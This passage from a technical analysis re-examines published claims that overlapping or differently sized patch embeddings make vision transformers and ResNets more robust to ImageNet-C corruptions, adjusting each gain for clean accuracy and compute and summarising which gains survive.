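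In DeiT-S the average surplus is about 0.8 points, less than half of the unadjusted gain. Based on the spread between Wang and colleagues' seeds, a single normalised score has a standard deviation of around 0.5, and all three comparisons share one baseline run. The average surplus could therefore be a small real effect or chance. The three surpluses show no clear pattern with kernel width, which suggests noise.

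The Swin-T result depends on which published baseline is used. If the lowest, 59.6, replaces 61.96 and clean accuracy is left unchanged, the surplus shrinks to about 0.5 points for k = 1 and k = 2 but is still a little over 2 points for the wider kernels. This is a harsh test because it mixes two groups' scoring pipelines.

Matching for compute hardly changes the comparison. From Swin-T to Swin-B, compute rises 3.4-fold and normalised mCE falls by 7.5 points, or about 4.2 for each doubling. The widest kernel adds 5% to Swin-T's compute, which would lower normalised mCE by about 0.3 points at that rate. Subtracting this as well as the correction for clean accuracy would count the same effect twice, because larger models are also more accurate.

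The evidence from networks designed with overlap is mixed. Restoring overlap in CvT-13 raises clean accuracy by 1.4 points and lowers normalised mCE by 7.75 points. Based on the slopes of the transformer families above, the accuracy gain would account for 2.9 to 5.3 points of that fall, leaving 2.4 to 4.9 points unexplained. Overlap in later stages may account for part of the remainder.

The PVTv2-B1 results are less encouraging. It is unclear which of the model's two ablated versions lacks the overlap. If the better version lacks it, overlap adds 0.67 points of clean accuracy, which predicts a fall of 2.0 in normalised mCE, but the observed fall is only 0.8. If the worse version lacks it, the predicted fall is 3.6 and the observed fall is 4.5. The observed fall minus the predicted fall is therefore either −1.2 or +0.9.

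PVTv2 has convolutions in its feed-forward layers. When Swin-T and Swin-B also have such layers, overlapping patches produce a surplus of only 0.7 points in Swin-T and 0.9 in Swin-B.

### Large patches in ResNets

Wang and colleagues designed their ResNet experiments to keep compute almost constant, so only clean accuracy needs adjusting. The slope between ResNet-50 and ResNet-200 is 9.0/3.3, or about 2.7 points of plain corruption error per point of clean accuracy. This slope is less certain than those within DeiT because the larger network may have had a different training recipe. The table averages the four ResNet variants.

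| Stem in place of the ResNet stem | Clean accuracy | Expected fall in plain error | Observed fall | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patchify, p = 4 | +0.15 | 0.4 | −0.7 | −1.1 |
| Patchify, p = 8 | +0.03 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Patchify, p = 16 | −1.68 | −4.6 | 5.0 | 9.6 |
| Convolutional | −0.28 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

Matching on clean accuracy strengthens the result for 16×16 patches. Clean accuracy fell, so corruption error should have risen by about 4.6 points, but it fell by 5.0. The gap between expected and observed error is between 8.9 and 10.9 points in each of the four variants. Using a logit line through the same two ResNets gives an average gap of 9.5 points, so curvature makes little difference over this range.

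The 9.6-point difference is between the patchify network and a hypothetical ResNet with the same clean accuracy. Compared with the real ResNet, the patchify network has 5.0 points less corruption error and 1.7 points lower clean accuracy. The slope used to adjust for clean accuracy accounts for almost half of the 9.6 points, but it doesn't change which network has the lower corruption error.

The 8×8 stem needs almost no adjustment, so its gain of about 2 points is probably the most reliable estimate of patch size's effect in convolutional networks. The extra depth in stage 3 may contribute to that gain.

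The convolutional stem also has a small surplus, which its coarser grid or extra blocks could explain. On the same 14×14 grid, 16×16 patches have 4.3 points lower corruption error and 1.4 points lower clean accuracy than that stem, for a surplus of about 8.

### Patch size at equal compute

Released transformers with smaller patches usually use more compute, but a large model with large patches can use about as much compute as a small model with small ones. Bhojanapalli and colleagues report results for such a pair, ViT-L/32 and ViT-B/16, both pretrained on JFT-300M. ViT-L/32 has a clean accuracy of 84.40% and an ImageNet-C accuracy, averaged over 19 corruption types, of 70.94%, while ViT-B/16 has 84.14% and 67.70%.

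The compute of a transformer with L blocks, width d and T tokens is approximately

$$L\,(12\,T d^2 + 2\,T^2 d),$$

where a multiplication and the addition that follows count as one operation, as is usual in this literature. The first term covers the layers that handle each token separately, and the second covers the comparisons between tokens. ViT-L has 24 blocks of width 1,024, and ViT-B has 12 of width 768. A 384×384 image, with one extra token for the classification, gives 145 tokens at p = 32 and 577 at p = 16. With the patch embedding included, ViT-L/32 needs about 45 billion FLOPs and ViT-B/16 about 55 billion.

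At 224×224 the same formula gives 15 billion for ViT-L/32 and 61 billion for ViT-L/16, matching the figures quoted in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022).

The model with larger patches is 3.2 points more accurate on corrupted images, uses about 18% less compute, and has nearly the same clean accuracy. Judging by the other JFT models, the 0.26-point difference in clean accuracy explains at most 0.7 of those 3.2 points.

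Model size alone could account for most of the gap between ViT-L/32 and ViT-B/16, so this comparison is not yet evidence for large patches. ViT-L/32 has 307 million parameters and ViT-B/16 has 86 million. After ImageNet-21k pretraining, ViT-L/32 also beats ViT-B/32, which has the same patch size, by 2.3 points on ImageNet-C despite having 0.2 points lower clean accuracy.

The full set of pretrained models provides some evidence on whether it is better to use extra compute for a larger model or for smaller patches. For each option, the next table gives the points of ImageNet-C accuracy gained per point of clean accuracy.

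| Pretraining | ViT-B to ViT-L, p = 32 | ViT-B to ViT-L, p = 16 | p = 32 to 16, ViT-B | p = 32 to 16, ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k | gain without higher clean accuracy | 3.7 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| JFT-300M | 2.2 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

In every case, enlarging the model raises accuracy on corrupted images more per point of clean accuracy gained than using smaller patches does. The enlarged inputs may explain some of this difference. Even so, smaller patches seem to improve accuracy on corrupted images no more than their gain in clean accuracy would suggest.

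With little training data, by contrast, smaller patches do better at equal compute on both clean and corrupted images. Chen and colleagues trained ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/32 on ImageNet alone at 224×224, where the formula gives 4.6 and 4.4 billion FLOPs respectively. Under ordinary training, ViT-S/16 is ahead by 4.9 points on clean images and 2.5 on corrupted ones, even though it has a quarter of the parameters. With sharpness-aware minimisation, it is ahead by 4.5 and 2.3. Its lead is only about half as large on corrupted images, whereas the usual trends predict a larger lead there.

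Comparing models across these training sets requires more care than comparing models trained on the same one. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) points out that measuring clean accuracy on ImageNet alone is problematic when models learned from different data, and proposes another metric for that case. This problem does not affect the JFT pair, because both models had the same pretraining and fine-tuning sets. It would affect a comparison of ViT-L/32 pretrained on JFT-300M with a DeiT trained only on ImageNet.

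### Matching whole architectures

Some papers compare matched models without isolating the effect of the stem. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) compares DeiT-S and ResNet-50, which have 76.8% and 76.9% clean accuracy and 22 and 25 million parameters, respectively, so clean accuracy does not explain the transformer's advantage on shifted images. The paper attributes this advantage to self-attention, but the two networks also have different stems, and matching accuracy and size does not separate the effects of attention and stem. The later ResNet experiments showed how much of the gap on ImageNet-C changing the stem could close.

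Pinto and colleagues object to matching models by parameter count. For example, ViT-L has almost the same number of parameters with 16-pixel patches as with 32-pixel patches, but needs four times the compute. They also criticise using one training recipe for every network, since it may handicap some of them. They compared ViT, Swin, ConvNeXt and BiT (a large ResNet) as released, mostly with ImageNet-21k pretraining, and found no clear winner between convolutional networks and transformers.

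The study provides limited evidence about patch size. It tests on new photographs, drawings, sketches and hard natural images, but not on ImageNet-C, and it leaves out ViTs with 32-pixel patches because they did worse throughout. It still includes an informative pair in ViT-L/16, which reaches 84.4% on clean images, and Swin-B, which has 4-pixel patches and reaches 84.7%.

| Test set | ViT-L/16, p = 16 | Swin-B, p = 4 |
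|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 61.5% | 59.6% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.0% | 45.1% |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs) | 74.3% | 74.7% |
| ImageNet-A (hard photographs) | 47.1% | 49.7% |

Each model leads on two sets, and ViT-L/16 needs about four times the compute. These results show no general advantage for large patches, but they don't justify the same conclusion about noise and blur, because Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between effective robustness to image corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNet-V2.

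Pinto and colleagues also show that a match on clean accuracy can depend on how the images are prepared. When they switched from one standard method to the settings recommended for each model, the smallest BiT's accuracy rose from 74.0% to 80.1% on clean images and from 11.0% to 26.9% on ImageNet-A, while the transformers' accuracy barely changed. At a slope of 2 or 3, a six-point change in clean accuracy would far outweigh every stem effect in the literature.

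### Which gains survive

The table lists the adjusted results, with falls and surpluses in points on the stated scale. A positive surplus is an improvement beyond what clean accuracy predicts.

| Claimed gain | Scale | Observed fall in error | Surplus | Compute | Does the gain survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional embedding in DeiT-Ti | Normalised mCE | 1.9 | −1.1 | Not reported | No, clean accuracy explains it |
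| Tokens-to-token embedding in DeiT-Ti | Normalised mCE | 1.5 | −4.3 | Higher, amount not reported | No |
| Overlap in DeiT-S, mean of three widths | Normalised mCE | 1.8 | 0.8 | Up to 1.5% more | Uncertain, within noise |
| Overlap in Swin-T | Normalised mCE | 4.2 to 5.9 | 2.7 to 4.7 | Up to 5% more | Yes for wide kernels, less surely for narrow ones |
| Overlap in Swin-B | Normalised mCE | 2.8 to 4.0 | 2.9 to 5.0 | Up to 2% more | Yes |
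| Overlap in CvT-13 | Normalised mCE | 7.8 | 2.4 to 4.9 | Not reported | Probably, but perhaps not from the stem alone |
| Overlap in PVTv2-B1 | Normalised mCE | 0.8 or 4.5 | −1.2 or 0.9 | Not reported | Uncertain |
| 4×4 patches in ResNets | Plain error | −0.7 | −1.1 | Slightly less | No gain to begin with |
| 8×8 patches in ResNets | Plain error | 2.3 | 2.2 | Matched | Yes |
| 16×16 patches in ResNets | Plain error | 5.0 | 9.6 | Matched | Yes, and matching strengthens it |
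| 8×8 in place of 16×16 patches in DeiT-Ti | Normalised mCE | −5.3 | −8.7 | 15% more | No, smaller patches do worse |
| ViT-L/32 over ViT-B/16, JFT-300M | Error over 19 types | 3.2 | 2.5 to 2.9 | About 18% less | Yes, but model size may be the cause |
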